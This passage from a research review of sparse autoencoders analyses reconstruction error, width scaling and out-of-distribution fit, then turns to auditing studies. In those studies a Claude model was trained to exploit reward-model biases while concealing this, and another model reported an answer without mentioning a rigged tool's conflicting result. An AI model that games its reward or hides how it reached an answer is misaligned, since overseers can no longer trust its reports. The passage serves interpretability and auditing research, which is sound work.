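Reconstruction error includes everything an SAE has missed, but FVU gives only its size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the error consists of, using Gemma Scope and *Llama Scope*. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts each error from the original activation:

$$B\,x \approx x - \hat{x}$$

The prediction explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half, so the error is not purely random noise. The size of the error was even easier to predict. A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

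Shrinkage alone could make an SAE's error predictable. If an SAE always returned 90% of the activation $x$, the error would be exactly $0.1x$ and perfectly predictable, although no concept would be missing. Engels and colleagues checked for shrinkage and found that it was not the main cause. They conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large sets of directions.

They call the rest of the error nonlinear. In the middle layers they studied, this part stayed about the same size as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0. Suppose a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.20, half of it predictable. If a wider SAE with the same L0 reduces the FVU to 0.15, the predictable part has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.05 and the nonlinear part is still 0.10. If this pattern held at every width, widening the SAE would never bring the FVU below 0.10.

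Even if some of this error is the unstructured noise that Gao and colleagues suspected, it affects the language model's output. When Engels and colleagues added the two parts of the error to the model separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. They also trained SAEs on each part. Those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less accurately and had less interpretable latents than those trained on the predictable part, so the nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts that a larger SAE could learn. Using a slower search instead of the encoder to choose the active latents reduced the nonlinear part only slightly.

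Wide and narrow SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. If an SAE reconstructs a passage badly, a wider one from the same suite may not do much better.

#### What wider SAEs add

Engels and colleagues cite a finding by Bussmann and colleagues that wider SAEs have two kinds of new latents. Some represent concepts that the smaller SAE lacked, while others come from feature splitting. Only the first kind extends coverage, and an SAE's width does not indicate how many of its new latents are of that kind.

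There may also be no width at which the latents become basic units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* used a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions. According to Paulo and Belrose's description, the meta-SAE could break single latents down into more specific parts. An SAE with a million latents is therefore not necessarily closer to a complete list of a model's concepts than one with 65,000, even if it reconstructs the model's activations better.

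### Text unlike the training data

Most public SAEs were trained on general text such as web pages, but many users want to study chat models, code or medical records. A concept common in a user's text may have been too rare in the training data to get its own latent.

In DeepMind's harmful-intent test, probes lost AUROC on unfamiliar prompts when they used the SAE's reconstruction. Training the SAE further on chat data recovered only about a fifth of that loss, so the mismatch between its original training text and chat data seems to explain only part of it.

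For Gemma Scope 2's chat data, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from the public collections OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M and generated the replies with the Gemma chat models. The SAEs were therefore trained on replies in the chat models' own style, which may differ from the style of replies in a ready-made dataset.

McDougall and colleagues trained the base-model SAEs further instead of starting again because earlier DeepMind work had found that SAEs usually transfer from base to chat models without replacing a large share of their latents. Starting from the base SAE also makes the two versions easier to compare, but it means a latent found in both is not independent evidence, as with the shared seed in the first Gemma Scope. Chat prompts also cover only some uses, so a hospital's records could be as unfamiliar to the chat SAE as to the base one.

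An SAE may score well on a benchmark yet fit ordinary text poorly. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on deliberately unrepresentative activations, repeatedly choosing the one farthest from those already selected. With 5 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, the selected activation vectors were 29% longer on average than those in the full data. SAEs trained this way had higher automated interpretability scores than SAEs trained on randomly selected activations in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstruction was worse.

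Users can measure part of the problem by calculating FVU, delta loss and L0 on a few thousand passages of their own text. If FVU is much higher than on general text, the SAE is a poor fit. A normal FVU is less informative, because an SAE can lose a rare concept without raising the average much.

### Success in real investigations

Auditing exercises come closest to a controlled test of practical value. Researchers train a language model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who do not know the flaw try to find it with different sets of tools.

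*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports such an exercise at Anthropic. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of earning high scores from its reward model, which rates responses during training. Claude had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

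The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the target, search the target's training data, inspect SAE latents or use a natural language autoencoder, which uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

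Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that SAEs "do not reliably improve win rates in any configuration". The agent found latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the cause even without the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text, but the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the target model, which had already learned about the invented study. The SAE had only activations on text that never mentioned the study to learn from. The result is good evidence that an SAE trained on general text can miss the concept that matters most, but weaker evidence about SAEs trained on more relevant text.

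In an earlier version of the exercise by Bricken and colleagues, as summarised by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. SAEBench scores would probably not have predicted this difference, since none of the benchmark's tasks concern reward models. The difference also suggests that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. Marks's example of semantic search doing well in a similar exercise supports this possibility.

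Neither exercise shows whether higher benchmark scores lead to more successful audits. Testing that would require several SAEs for the same target, trained on the same text but differing in benchmark score. The same agent would then repeat the audit many times with each SAE.

SAEs have been more useful for checking an explanation that investigators already had. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Output from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Researchers then traced the influence of SAE latents on the reply and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. This latent had more influence on the final answer than a latent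 for the tool's result. This is a single case, but checking an explanation this way requires the SAE to cover only the concepts in that explanation.

Simpler tools have also succeeded in practice. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an investigation of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). The speaker says the method that worked was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. Cammarata argues for studying neurons directly instead of training an SAE.

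Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes the team's earlier main aim as fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. This decision about priorities is not a test result for SAEs.

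Someone using a public SAE can get the most direct evidence by testing the latents their investigation relies on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests three checks. If a latent seems to represent refusal, for example, zeroing it should make the model refuse less, activating it alone should cause refusals, and neither change should affect unrelated behaviour.
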